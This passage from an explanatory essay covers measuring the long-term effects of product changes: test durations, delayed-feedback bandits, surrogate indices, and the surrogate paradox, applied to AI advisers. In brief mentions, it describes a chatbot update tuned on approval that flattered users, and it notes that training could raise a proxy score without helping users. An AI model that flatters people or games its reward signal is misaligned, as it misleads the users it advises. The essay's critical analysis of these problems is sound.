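Few long tests are made public, and it is hard to say which way this biases the published evidence. Researchers may favour surprising reversals, as the workshop's participants suspected. Companies may prefer to publish cases in which they accepted a short-term loss for their users' sake and later benefited, a description that fits the YouTube, Google and notification cases fairly well. The participants have seen many unpublished tests, so their agreement deserves some weight, but they acknowledge that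 systematic public evidence is scarce.

Even rare reversals could matter a great deal. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and if only 1% of these reversed, the short-term result would have the wrong sign in at least 100 of them. The harm would also depend on which changes were involved. Reversals could be more common among the changes an operator launches than among those it tests, because selecting changes for high early scores favours those with misleading scores.

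### From feeds to chatbots

The general rule that short-term and long-term results usually agree probably holds for minor changes to a chatbot, such as a new button or a faster reply. But retraining an adviser changes the content of its advice, and the platforms have seen the most reversals with changes to content quality.

Counting a chatbot's messages can mislead in much the same way as counting Bing's queries. A user who gets a vague answer may send three more messages to clarify it, which would count as engagement. Sessions per user would be a better measure, but it depends on people realising that they were badly served. People usually notice a bad search result at once, but they may not notice bad pension advice for decades. The flattered participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also said that they were more likely to come back.

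Some Bing users stayed but stopped trusting it with difficult searches, which suggests that what people ask about is more useful to measure than whether they return. People might keep using a chatbot every day to tidy up emails but stop asking it about their health or money. An operator could look for this by randomly assigning users to groups and tracking what the same people ask about over several months. This wouldn't identify people who trust the chatbot more than they should.

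The failed GPT-4o update is the most famous case of a chatbot tuned on short-term approval, but it has no long-term result. OpenAI rightly withdrew the update within days, before anyone could learn from it whether users eventually tire of flattery.

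## What does it cost to wait for long-term results?

An operator could catch many slow harms by running every test for six months, but could then test far fewer changes. According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 tests a year. They cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most tests lasted two weeks or less. A company that starts 10,000 tests a year has about 385 running at any time if each lasts two weeks, and 5,000 if each lasts six months. The tests have to share the same users, and engineers have to maintain every old version still in a test. If the new version is better, a long test also keeps it from some users for months.

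More users let a test detect smaller effects, but they don't shorten the wait for a long-term result. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem at Thumbtack, an online marketplace that sends people notifications and counts how many of them do something valuable, such as make a booking, within 30 days.

Chatbots change quickly enough to make some long-term results out of date. OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o came about ten weeks apart, so six-month results for one update would typically have arrived after two more updates. Those results could still have been useful, because a change to the training, such as a new reward signal, may carry over into later versions. But they would not have shown how that change worked when combined with the newer ones.

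### Many quick tests or a few slow ones?

A simple model shows when speed is worth the errors it causes. (All its figures are invented.) Suppose an operator has enough users to run ten tests at once. It can run 260 two-week tests a year or 20 half-year tests. Of the ideas it tests, 20% are good and add 1 unit of value if launched, 20% are bad and cost $h$ units, and the rest make no difference. Two-week tests lead it to launch 70% of the good ideas and 15% of the bad ones. Half-year tests are more accurate, and lead it to launch 90% of the good ideas and 2% of the bad ones. The yearly gains are

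$$\text{quick: } 260\,(0.2 \times 0.7 - 0.2 \times 0.15h) = 36.4 - 7.8h$$

$$\text{slow: } 20\,(0.2 \times 0.9 - 0.2 \times 0.02h) = 3.6 - 0.08h$$

| Cost of a bad launch ($h$) | Yearly gain from quick tests | Yearly gain from slow tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6 | 3.5 |
| 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 6 | −10.4 | 3.1 |

If a bad launch loses about as much as a good one gains, quick tests are much better. Each slow test is worth more, but the operator can run thirteen quick tests in its place. The two approaches break even when $h$ is about 4.2. Above that, slow tests are better, and above about 4.7, quick tests leave the operator worse off than launching nothing.

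The value of $h$ can differ between the operator and its users. Suppose a good idea is worth 1 unit to both, but a bad launch does 1 unit of harm to the operator and 6 to its users. With quick tests, the operator gains 28.6 units a year while its users lose 10.4. Quick testing is then the right choice for the operator's own long-term outcome, even though it is wrong for its users.

The model also assumes that the operator never runs out of ideas. If the operator had only 20 ideas a year worth testing, quick tests would gain $2.8 - 0.6h$, which is less than slow tests gain at any value of $h$. On the other hand, the model leaves out the months of benefit that users miss while a good idea is still in a slow test.

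An operator can run longer tests on changes that could do much more harm. It could test a new button for two weeks and a change to its advice on debt for six months. It could also launch the change to its advice after two weeks but keep a holdout, a group of users who stay on the old version, and withdraw the change if those users turn out to be better off. This would limit how many people a bad change affects, but it wouldn't help a customer who had already signed an expensive loan.

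### Netflix's early and late decisions

In the model, the case for quick tests depends on how many harmful changes they let through. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, using 200 A/B tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms that covered 1,098 new versions. For each version, they compared the launch decision Netflix would have made from 14 days of data with the one it would have made from 63 days.

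The early decision used a surrogate index, a forecast of the long-term result from early measurements. If $Y_{it}$ is the value of a metric for member $i$ on day $t$, the forecast of that member's daily average over 63 days is

$$\hat{\mu}_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{14} \beta_t Y_{it}$$

The researchers fitted the weights $\beta$ to data from the same members before the test began, or to data from a similar test. They then took the average forecast for members on the new version and subtracted the average for members on the old one. The new version passed if the difference was positive and statistically significant.

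The early and late decisions agreed about 95% of the time. Of the versions that passed on the early forecast, 79% also passed at 63 days (precision). The early forecast picked out 65% of the versions that passed at 63 days (recall).

The 95% figure is high largely because few versions passed. Together, the three figures imply that about 100 of every 1,000 versions passed at 63 days, so a company that launched nothing would have matched the 63-day decisions about 90% of the time. A company using the early forecast would have launched 65 of the versions that passed and about 17 that didn't.

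The early forecast never favoured a version that was significantly worse at 63 days. Deciding early mostly meant missing improvements, and a company can make up for that by testing more ideas. With a recall of 65%, Netflix would need about 53% more tests to find as many improvements, since 1 divided by 0.65 is roughly 1.53. Cutting tests from two months to two weeks could raise its testing capacity by as much as 300%. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that faster testing is probably worth the lost accuracy. They assume that the additional ideas would be as good as the existing ones, that the effects of separate changes add up, and that extra tests cost little.

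These assumptions may be reasonable for Netflix, but the study is weak evidence about advice. Its long-term result came after only nine weeks, and the 63-day average includes the first 14 days, so the short-term and long-term results were bound to agree to some extent. Viewers find out within an evening whether they like a film, but if the harm from bad advice appears after day 63, the early and late decisions can agree perfectly and both be wrong. In the model, quick tests do better at any value of $h$ if they let no bad changes through, but Netflix's result supports that assumption only for harms that show up in its metric within nine weeks.

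### Learning when results arrive late

An operator running an A/B test collects results before making a decision. It can instead use a bandit, an algorithm that tries options and chooses the better ones more often as results come in. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. Researchers judge a bandit by its regret, the total value lost compared with always choosing the best option. If the best notification leads 10% of people to book and another leads 7%, each use of the weaker one adds 0.03 bookings to the regret.

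Delay increases the bandit's regret because the bandit has to keep choosing before the results of its earlier choices arrive. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) showed that delay adds to the regret when each option's average quality stays fixed, but multiplies it when quality can change in any way, which theorists call the adversarial case.

Later work has made these results more precise. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, give an algorithm that nearly achieves the best possible guarantee in both cases. Suppose there are $K$ options and $T$ choices, and each result arrives $d$ choices late. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, regret is at most

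$$\text{fixed quality: } \sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0} \frac{\log T}{\Delta_i} + \frac{d}{K}\sum_i \Delta_i \qquad\qquad \text{changing quality: } \sqrt{KT} + \sqrt{dT}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is how much worse option $i$ is than the best one. In each case the first term is the ordinary cost of learning and the second comes from the delay. When quality is fixed, the second term is $d$ times the average gap between an option and the best one. The bandit makes about $d$ uninformed choices, pays for them once, and then has a steady supply of results. When quality changes, the results are always out of date, so the cost keeps growing with $T$.

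For example, suppose an adviser makes 1,000 recommendations a day, chooses among ten options, and learns each result after 60 days, so it makes 60,000 choices before the first result arrives. If quality is fixed and the average option yields 0.03 fewer bookings per recommendation than the best, the delay loses about 1,800 bookings, once. If quality can change arbitrarily, the delay term over a year is about 148,000, compared with 1,900 for losses from ordinary learning. These figures are worst-case guarantees, not forecasts, and most real advice falls in between, since products and users change but not in the most damaging way possible. The example still shows why an operator whose options change often has more to lose from delay.

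Early signals can help. In *Delayed Bandits*, Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023) study a bandit that sees one of $S$ possible signals immediately and the final result $d$ choices later. If the relationship between signals and results is stable, the worst-case regret grows like

$$\sqrt{(K + \min\{S, d\})\,T}$$

Without signals, the growth rate would be $\sqrt{(K + d)T}$. If the only signals are a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and no rating, $S$ is 3, so 3 effectively replaces the delay of 60,000 choices in the growth rate. The bandit quickly learns the average result that follows each signal and no longer needs to wait. But if the relationship between signals and results can change arbitrarily, the signals don't improve the worst-case guarantee.

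This method also assumes that the final result depends only on the signal, not on which option produced it. Advice can easily violate this assumption, since a useful answer and a flattering one may both get a thumbs-up but lead to very different results.

Thumbtack may have had a similar problem. Its bandit algorithm chose among about five notifications and learned from a same-day signal. Users who gave the signal were more likely to convert within 30 days, but the notifications with the strongest same-day response tended to have the worst conversion rates, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. Perhaps keen users respond to almost any message and also convert more often, so their responses reveal little about which message is best. With so few notifications, the correlation could be due to chance, and Lee and colleagues call the case an anecdote. In a later test of five notifications, the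 one-day signal again favoured some that ranked in the middle or near the bottom after 25 days, but that ranking was uncertain too.

### Learning from partial results

Part of a long-term result is often visible early, so an operator doesn't have to choose between a same-day signal and a result that takes two months. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, used this to recommend new podcasts on Spotify. They wanted to find "sticky" podcasts, which people keep listening to after discovering them, and measured stickiness as the average number of days a new listener returned in the next 59 days. Half of the podcasts in their data scored between 2.6 and 4.6 days. If Spotify waited for the full result, it would learn nothing about a new podcast for two months.

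Their method starts with the listening records of older podcasts. From these it learns a typical pattern of daily listening, $\mu$, how much that pattern varies between podcasts, $\Sigma$, and how much individual listeners vary around their podcast's average, $V$. It assumes at first that a new podcast will follow the typical pattern, but attaches a wide margin of uncertainty. When a listener's first $\ell$ days of records, $z_\ell$, come in, it revises the expected pattern for all 59 days:

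$$\mu' = \mu + \Sigma_{\text{all},\,\ell}\,(\Sigma_{\ell,\ell} + V_{\ell,\ell})^{-1}\,(z_\ell - \mu_\ell)$$

The last bracket is the difference between what the listener did and what was forecast. The terms before it use that difference to revise the forecast, including for days that haven't happened yet. If older podcasts with unusually many listeners on day 8 also tended to have many on day 40, then a strong day 8 raises the forecast for day 40. The revision is small when individual listeners vary a lot, because one person's behaviour is then weak evidence about the podcast. The forecast's margin of uncertainty also narrows as more records arrive.

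The bandit chooses each recommendation by Thompson sampling. It draws a random stickiness value for each podcast from its plausible range, then recommends the podcast with the highest draw. A podcast that is probably good gets many recommendations, and an uncertain one gets some, which produces the data needed to judge it. A podcast that has clearly done badly in its first week gets few, with no need to wait until day 59.

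McDonald and colleagues tested the method on records of podcasts released between September 2021 and March 2022. Given enough listeners, eight days of data explained half of the variation in stickiness between podcasts, and a month explained 95%. They then simulated 180 days of recommendations for 200 podcasts that were new to the method. A bandit that waited for complete results made uninformed choices for the first 60 days. Another, which rated podcasts by whether listeners returned on the second day, did as well as the new method for about a month, but then settled on a few mediocre podcasts and stopped improving. The new method came close to an imaginary bandit that received all 59 days of data at once.

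An extended version of the paper, by Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), adds a guarantee that the regret on any given day is at most the usual bound for delayed results multiplied by $e^{-V_t}$, where $V_t$ measures how much the partial results available on day $t$ reveal about the final ones. (This omits a small rounding term.) If partial results reveal nothing, $V_t$ is zero and the method does no better than waiting. If they remove three quarters of the remaining variance in the estimate of a podcast's stickiness, the bound is halved.

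The extended version also reports a two-month A/B test on a Spotify home-page shelf with hundreds of millions of users. The existing system already ranked podcasts by expected listening over 60 days, but it learned only from complete 60-day records and gave every new podcast the same default stickiness. The new system also learned from partial records. The table shows how it changed results per appearance of a podcast on a user's screen.

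| | Recent podcasts | All podcasts |
|---|---|---|
| New listeners | nearly +30% | slightly lower |
| Days of listening over 60 days | over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | over +50% | over +10% |

Across all podcasts, the better system attracted slightly fewer new listeners, so an operator that judged it by that early metric alone might have rejected it. Spotify ran further tests and then used the method to recommend podcasts to hundreds of millions of people.

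The A/B test supports the forecasting method more than the bandit, because the tested system always ranked podcasts by their expected value and did not deliberately try uncertain ones. It was compared with a system that ignored all recent evidence about new podcasts, which left a lot of room for improvement.

The method depends heavily on data from older podcasts. When the researchers removed what it had learned from them and ran the simulation again, it did about as badly as waiting for complete results. An operator with a new kind of adviser would have no such data, and a major change to an existing adviser could make the old patterns misleading. Podcasts are also an unusually easy case, because the long-term result is the sum of daily behaviour that Spotify can see. A person who follows advice to change pension provider doesn't produce a daily record of how well it is going. The operator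 might have to ask, and people's early impressions might reveal little about the final result.

Checking how advice turned out can be expensive as well as slow, since it may take an interview or an expert review. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, propose a bandit algorithm that chooses which outcomes to measure. It receives a free early signal after each choice, but can measure the true outcome in only $B$ of $T$ cases. It is more likely to measure an outcome if the result would help distinguish between competing strategies and if the early signal leaves the outcome uncertain.

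The method uses a forecast $h$ based on the early signal and corrects it with the measured outcomes. If it measures a case with probability $\rho$, and the true outcome is $Y$, it records

$$h + \frac{Q}{\rho}\,(Y - h)$$

where $Q$ is 1 if it measured the outcome and 0 if it did not. Suppose the early signal is flattering, so that the forecast is always 0.8 when the true average is 0.5, and the method measures one case in ten. It records 0.8 for the nine cases it doesn't measure, but multiplies the error in the tenth by ten, so the overall average comes out at 0.5. A misleading early signal therefore adds noise but doesn't bias the result.

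Measuring fewer outcomes slows learning, but less than proportionally. The bound on regret grows in proportion to $1 + \sqrt{T/B}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so measuring one outcome in a hundred instead of all of them makes the bound 5.5 times larger. In simulations, the method had lower regret than versions that used only one of its two criteria for deciding what to measure. An operator could do the same by interviewing a small, carefully chosen sample of the people it has advised. However, Lee and Kosorok assume that an outcome is available as soon as it is requested, so the method reduces the number of interviews but not the months of waiting before each one.

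## Can early indicators stand in for late outcomes?

Zhang and colleagues found that Netflix's two-week forecasts led to the same decision as its two-month results about 95% of the time. Whether other operators can rely on such forecasts depends on assumptions that medical statisticians began to spell out in the 1980s.

Finding out whether a cancer drug lengthens life can take years, so researchers often measure something sooner, such as tumour size. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition that such a substitute, or surrogate, should meet. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate measurement, also knowing whether the patient took the drug should not help them predict survival. For example, two patients whose tumours have shrunk equally should have the same prospects, even if only one took the drug. If the drug also affects survival by damaging the heart, tumour size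 does not meet the condition.

A single measurement rarely captures all of a treatment's effects. Smaller school classes, for example, may raise pupils' later earnings by improving their maths, language and social skills, but a maths test would measure only part of that improvement. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines several early measurements, weighting each by how well it predicts the late outcome.

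Their method needs two sets of data. Past records contain people's early measurements $S$, their background characteristics $X$ and their late outcome $Y$. The new experiment has $S$ and $X$, but $Y$ hasn't happened yet. The researcher first uses the past records to estimate

$$h(s, x) = E[Y \mid S = s,\, X = x]$$

which is the average late outcome among people with early measurements $s$ and background $x$. As at Netflix, the researcher then calculates $h$ for everyone in the experiment and subtracts the control group's average from the treated group's.

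The past records needn't include anyone who received the treatment, so a company can forecast the effect of a feature that nobody has used before. This is very convenient, but it depends on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** the treated and control groups differ only by chance, once the researcher has allowed for their backgrounds. An A/B test ensures this.
- **Surrogacy:** the early measurements together meet Prentice's condition, so the treatment has no effect on the late outcome that they fail to capture.
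- **Comparability:** people with the same early measurements and background have the same average late outcome in the past records as in the new experiment.

Athey and colleagues prove that the index gives the true long-term effect if all three conditions hold. They also prove that no one can tell from the two sets of data whether the conditions hold, because the experiment has no late outcomes and the past records don't show who was treated.

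Surrogacy is especially doubtful for a permanent change to an AI adviser, because the new version will go on advising people for months after the test. Suppose two users each visit four times a week during a two-week test, one with the new version and one with the old. Surrogacy requires that they be equally likely to stay, whatever the new version does after the test. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* offers a framework for such cases that forecasts from the version people receive as well as from their early behaviour.

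### Forecasting nine years from eighteen months

Athey and colleagues tested their method on GAIN, a 1980s Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, then followed them for nine years. The programme raised average employment over that period by 6.4 percentage points.

To test whether Riverside's later results could have been predicted sooner, Athey and colleagues set those results aside and fitted an index to the records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. The index used early measurements of employment, earnings and welfare payments. The table compares its forecasts with the effect on employment up to the time of each forecast, in percentage points.

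| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Forecast for all nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

Over the first six quarters, the programme's average effect was nearly twice its nine-year average, because its early lead later shrank. The index used data from the other places to estimate how much early employment tends to last. Its forecast of 6.1 was close to the actual nine-year average and was available seven and a half years earlier.

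After one quarter, however, the index was badly wrong, and there was little sign of this in its margin of error. Its forecast of 1.1 had a standard error of only 0.3, so the usual 95% range would have run from about 0.5 to 1.7. Sigerson and colleagues report the same problem at online platforms. The margin of error around an index accounts for chance but not for false assumptions.

Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had all nine years of data. Among people with the same measurements for the first three quarters, those in the programme still did 2.4 points better over the nine years, so the early measurements missed part of its effect. With six quarters, the unexplained difference was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of indices that have passed such checks, so that people evaluating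 later job-training programmes don't have to wait nine years to learn how many quarters of data they need.

The data did not support the assumption of comparability. With six quarters of data, people in Riverside had an average employment rate 1.1 points lower than similar people elsewhere, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The forecast was probably still accurate because a gap that affects everyone in Riverside equally cancels out when the control group's average is subtracted from the treated group's. The gap would not have cancelled out if, for example, early jobs had lasted longer in Riverside than elsewhere.

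The estimate depended heavily on the assumptions. Without surrogacy, six quarters of data were compatible with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. Without comparability, the range was from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 19.4.

Other tests are fairly encouraging. In *Estimating long term treatment effects without long term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang checked the method against a range of randomised trials and found that it underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. This error is small, and it is on the cautious side when the treatment helps. But if the method also underestimates harm, it would make harmful treatments look less harmful than they are.

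*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index to decide which customers a company should target. After the first month, the index's estimates of the effect on revenue were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Targeting customers by their revenue in the first one to six months, without an index, did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice.

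### The surrogate paradox

Suppose an operator's past records show that the share of users who are still active after six months is

$$h = 0.20 + 0.05 \times \text{weekly visits}$$

A new version of the adviser raises average visits from 4.0 to 4.4 a week. Retention predicted by the index rises from 0.40 to 0.42, or two more users kept out of every hundred.

Now suppose that the new version gets some of its extra visits by giving vaguer answers, and that users gradually lose trust in it. This loss of trust lowers retention by 0.03 but doesn't show up in the early visits. The true effect is then

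$$\underbrace{0.05 \times 0.4}_{\text{through visits}} \; - \underbrace{0.03}_{\text{through trust}} = -0.01$$

This is called the surrogate paradox. The change raises visits, and visits raise retention, yet the change lowers retention. The operator has measured everything correctly except trust. A bigger test would only make the operator more confident in the forecast of +0.02.

The obvious remedy is to add more short-term measures. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that uses clicks on an advertisement to predict purchases. This works while the advertisements are informative, because people click when they want the product. Clickbait also draws clicks from people who don't want the product, and adding the time they spend on the website would help to detect it. The operator of an AI adviser could similarly track whether people still ask it about health or money. The index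 needn't be perfect, since in this example it would have the correct sign if it captured more than two thirds of the damage from lost trust.

The weight on visits may also be wrong. People with a lot of free time may visit more often and be more likely to stay, whatever the adviser does. This is called confounding, where a hidden cause affects both the indicator and the outcome. If an extra weekly visit really raises retention by only 0.02, the new version raises retention by 0.008 through visits, and its true effect is −0.022. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that confounding can make an index overstate long-term effects even if the early measurements capture every route from the change to the outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the index for use when there is confounding.

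### Should an index learn from users or from experiments?

An operator can fit an index to ordinary users' records, which are plentiful, but most participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop expected such an index to be biased. Those from media platforms doubted that anyone could fully remove the confounding between early and late engagement.

Pandora's 21-month experiment with the number of advertisements provides the clearest evidence. Goli and colleagues (2025) compared its results with estimates from methods that don't rely on the experiment's random assignment. According to Sigerson and colleagues, these estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with detailed controls and repeated observations of the same listeners. This could happen because people who listen for longer also hear more advertisements, which can make advertisements look harmless or even attractive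 in the records. The effects in Pandora's experiment after a year could be more than double those at two months, so an operator may have to wait a long time to see the full effect.

A biased index can still lead to good decisions. Two organisations at the workshop had indices based on ordinary records, and launch decisions based on these indices mostly matched those based on long-term results. But companies run so few long experiments that these checks could easily miss a serious failure.

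The alternative is to learn from past experiments. Each one measures how a change affected visits after two weeks and retention after six months. Because users were assigned at random, differences in their free time can't explain why one change did better than another. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2026) applies this approach to a related problem, using 2,226 advertising experiments at Meta to predict how many extra sales a campaign causes per dollar. The predictions explained 88% of the variation between campaigns, compared with 19% for the usual method, which credits a sale to the last advertisement clicked in the previous seven days.

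Learning from experiments has a trap of its own, called correlated measurement error. Even with random assignment, one group will by luck contain slightly more keen users, who both visit more and stay longer. The change then seems to have raised visits and retention together, even if it did nothing. Across many experiments, these accidents create a relationship between the two effects that looks causal. Its slope is

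$$\frac{b_{\text{real}}\,V_{\text{real}} + b_{\text{users}}\,V_{\text{luck}}}{V_{\text{real}} + V_{\text{luck}}}$$

where $b_{\text{real}}$ is the true slope, $b_{\text{users}}$ is the slope in ordinary users' records, and $V_{\text{real}}$ and $V_{\text{luck}}$ are the variances of the real and accidental effects on visits. If the true slope is 0.02, the slope among users is 0.05, and luck matters as much as the real effects, the operator will find a slope of 0.035. If none of the changes did anything, it will find 0.05, exactly the confounded figure that it ran the experiments to avoid.

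Sigerson and colleagues list several remedies:

- **Run larger experiments.** This reduces the role of luck, but each experiment then uses up more of the available users.
- **Use only the most reliable metrics or the strongest experiments.** This also reduces noise, but it may drop an important metric or base the index on a few unusual changes.
- **Estimate the error and remove it.** Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, developed ways to do this at Netflix.
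- **Split each experiment's users at random.** The operator takes the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other, so the same lucky draw can't raise both. Noise in the early effects still flattens the slope and needs a separate correction.
- **Test the decision rule itself.** The operator asks which rule would have produced the best long-term results in past experiments, without trying to explain why.

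An index learned only from experiments needs at least as many long experiments as it has early indicators. Those experiments should test changes similar to the one being evaluated, because an index learned from tests of notifications could be very misleading about a new ranking algorithm. Few operators have enough long experiments to build such an index.

### Why simple forecasts are hard to beat

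Workshop participants found that elaborate indices often did little better than an autosurrogate, which is the early value of the same metric the operator wants to forecast. For example, an operator can forecast the effect on daily users in six months by taking this week's effect, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor.

An autosurrogate has an advantage when the long-term average includes the early days, as it did at Netflix, because it is then part of what it predicts. It is also easier for managers to understand than an index built from fifty metrics, which they stop trusting if nobody can explain why it moved. Where decisions based on an autosurrogate already match nearly all of those based on the long-term outcome, a better index would improve few decisions.

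This is a lenient standard, though, because a forecast can get the decision right and the size of the effect wrong. In the GAIN study, the average effect over the first six quarters, used as an autosurrogate, correctly showed that the programme raised employment but put the benefit at nearly twice its actual size. That error wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted to know whether the programme helped, but it could matter a lot to someone deciding whether it was worth the money.

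Sigerson and colleagues also describe cases where autosurrogates do badly. Some outcomes have no early version, such as the share of users active in a month when the test lasts only two weeks. Others are rare events, such as travel bookings. Early revenue can mislead when raising it lowers engagement, and past patterns may not apply to a new product or a radical change. Important advice often involves several of these problems. For example, people seldom change their pension, and their retirement income has no early version that a two-week test could measure.

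### When the indicator becomes the target

An index that forecasts well may stop doing so once teams try to raise it. One workshop participant imagined a company that finds a link between engagement on day 7 and day 60. The company could raise day-7 engagement by sending every user a notification every seven days, without giving them any more reason to use the product on day 60.

Customers of Policygenius, an online insurance marketplace, took a long time to buy. kylejcaron (2023) recalls that experiments there often greatly improved the early steps towards a purchase but left sales six months later unchanged. The company turned to surrogate indices, which can help by giving less weight to steps that don't predict sales. But these indices are still early measurements, and Goodhart's law applies to them too.

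*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) lists the conditions for applying a forecast from an earlier group of users to a new experiment. The two groups must have similar backgrounds and early behaviour, and the link between early and late results must be stable. The treatments and their effects on the early indicator must also be similar. This last condition fails if a team has learned how to raise the indicator. Training an AI adviser on the index would probably cause a larger failure, since training can find ways to raise a score that no product team would think of.

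If users join an experiment gradually, the operator doesn't have to rely entirely on an earlier group. In one of the paper's examples, seven of ten groups had joined by the time of a review, and the first two had final outcomes. The operator can fit its forecast to those two and apply it to the rest, who use the same versions of the product.

Eppo, a company that sells testing software, suggests letting an algorithm optimise an early indicator inside a longer A/B test that measures the real outcome, with perhaps 10–20% of users in a holdout. The algorithm could still raise the indicator without improving the outcome, but the test would show the operator that this had happened.

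### New methods in 2026

Sometimes the outcome that matters is available by the end of a test but is too noisy to settle the decision. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes combining it with a more sensitive proxy. ("North star" is industry jargon for a company's main measure of success.) If $\hat{P}$ is the measured effect on the proxy and $\hat{Y}$ the measured effect on the north star, the decision depends on

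$$\hat{Z} = a\hat{P} + (1 - a)\hat{Y}$$

The best weights are approximately proportional to

$$\left(\Sigma + (1 + z^2)\,\frac{2\,\Omega}{n}\right)^{-1}\Gamma$$

$\Sigma$ describes how the real effects on the two metrics vary across experiments, $\Omega$ describes the variation between users, and $n$ is the number of users in each group. $\Gamma$ measures how closely each metric's real effects follow those on the north star, and $z$ is the threshold for statistical significance. In a small test, the $\Omega$ term is large and puts more weight on the less noisy metric, usually the proxy. As $n$ grows, that term vanishes and all the weight goes to the north star.

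Chou's simulations show why the weights should shift. An operator who looks only at the proxy is more likely to launch a change that does nothing for the north star when the test is larger. If real effects on the two metrics have a correlation of 0.8, then with Chou's other settings, such a change has about a 28% chance of passing on the proxy with 1,000 users per group, and about 45% with 20,000. The larger test is better at detecting the change's real effect on the proxy, but that effect doesn't carry over to the north star. A test of the north star would pass such a change only 5% of the time.

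Chou applied the method to 15 Netflix tests in which the proxy was clicks and the north star was plays. Clicks were about six times as sensitive as plays. The method put all the weight on clicks when each group had fewer than about 2 million members, 52% at 5 million and about 10% at 25 million. By Chou's estimates, the blend did better than either metric alone at every size. But the method can only use outcomes that the test has already measured, so it can't help with harm that appears a year later.

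In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) use finished experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to forecast the later effects of new ones. They record how each past change affected a metric day by day. For a new experiment, they find the past experiments whose effects followed the most similar path from days 6 to 19. They then fit a line that links those experiments' early effects to their effects on day 55, and use it to forecast the new experiment's effect on that day.

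This method forecasts the effect of a change directly, whereas a surrogate index forecasts each user's outcome and then compares the groups. The difference matters because outcomes at DoorDash fluctuated much more than effects did. Statistical tests on the 196 experiments also showed that effects and outcomes followed different paths over time, which suggests that surrogacy and comparability did not both hold. Hartog and colleagues repeatedly used 50 to 140 past experiments to forecast the next 50, and their errors were substantially smaller than those of methods that forecast the two groups' outcomes. They had only daily averages for each group, so they could not compare their method with a surrogate index built from individual users' data.

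A method like this could have caught the loss of trust in the surrogate paradox example if earlier changes that raised visits in the same way had also eroded trust, because their later results would show it. It would still miss a kind of harm that no earlier change had caused. Its accuracy may also look better than it is. The method's theory assumes experiments so large that chance hardly matters, but the effects on days 19 and 55 are measured on the same users and share the same random error. A forecast that partly tracks this error will match the measured day-55 effect better than the true one.

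Meta has taken another approach, which Day, Dalton and colleagues describe in a 2026 case study. According to Sigerson and colleagues, Meta uses past experiments as instruments to build a model that predicts long-term changes in new ones. An instrument is something that shifts the early metric and affects the late outcome only by doing so. Random assignment is a promising instrument because it is unrelated to how much free time users have. The model is also regularised, meaning its weights stay small unless the data strongly support larger ones. This helps when a company has many metrics and few long experiments. But the method still relies on the surrogacy assumption, because the instrument must affect the late outcome only through the early metric. If past changes affected retention through trust as well as through visits, the model could attribute to visits an effect that came from trust.

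### Indicators of how users fare

Most of these methods forecast results that matter to the operator. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022) aimed to improve users' long-term experience at Google, but the aspect they measured was whether people came back. An adviser that misleads people without their noticing would still score well on a perfect forecast of return visits.

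The mathematics also allows $Y$ to be the user's own outcome, as in the GAIN study, where it was participants' employment and earnings. Statsig's *The Causal Roundup* describes an online example in which a team wanted to increase confirmed hires. Because these take a long time to appear in the data, the team used predicted hires instead, based on signals such as job type and application quality. Applicants want to be hired too, although this metric wouldn't show whether they liked the job.

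The obvious early indicators for an AI adviser are returned goods, expressions of regret and follow-up surveys. No published study seems to have tested whether any of them predicts how users fare months later. The nearest evidence comes from the experiment with sponsored books, in which some participants showed regret when given a second chance to decide, and from Anthropic's study of Claude, in which low ratings seemed to accompany regretted actions but not false beliefs. Measures of regret will probably miss harm that people don't notice.

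Returned goods have the same weakness, and they are also easy to miscount. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users buy something on an adviser's recommendation and 20 return it. A pushier version persuades 200 to buy, and 30 return their purchases. The share of purchases returned falls from 20% to 15%, but returns per user rise by half. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* warns against metrics defined only for buyers, because the change being tested may alter who buys. The operator should count returns among everyone in the test. Surveys can also miss people, because those worst served by an adviser may have stopped using it and may never see the questionnaire.

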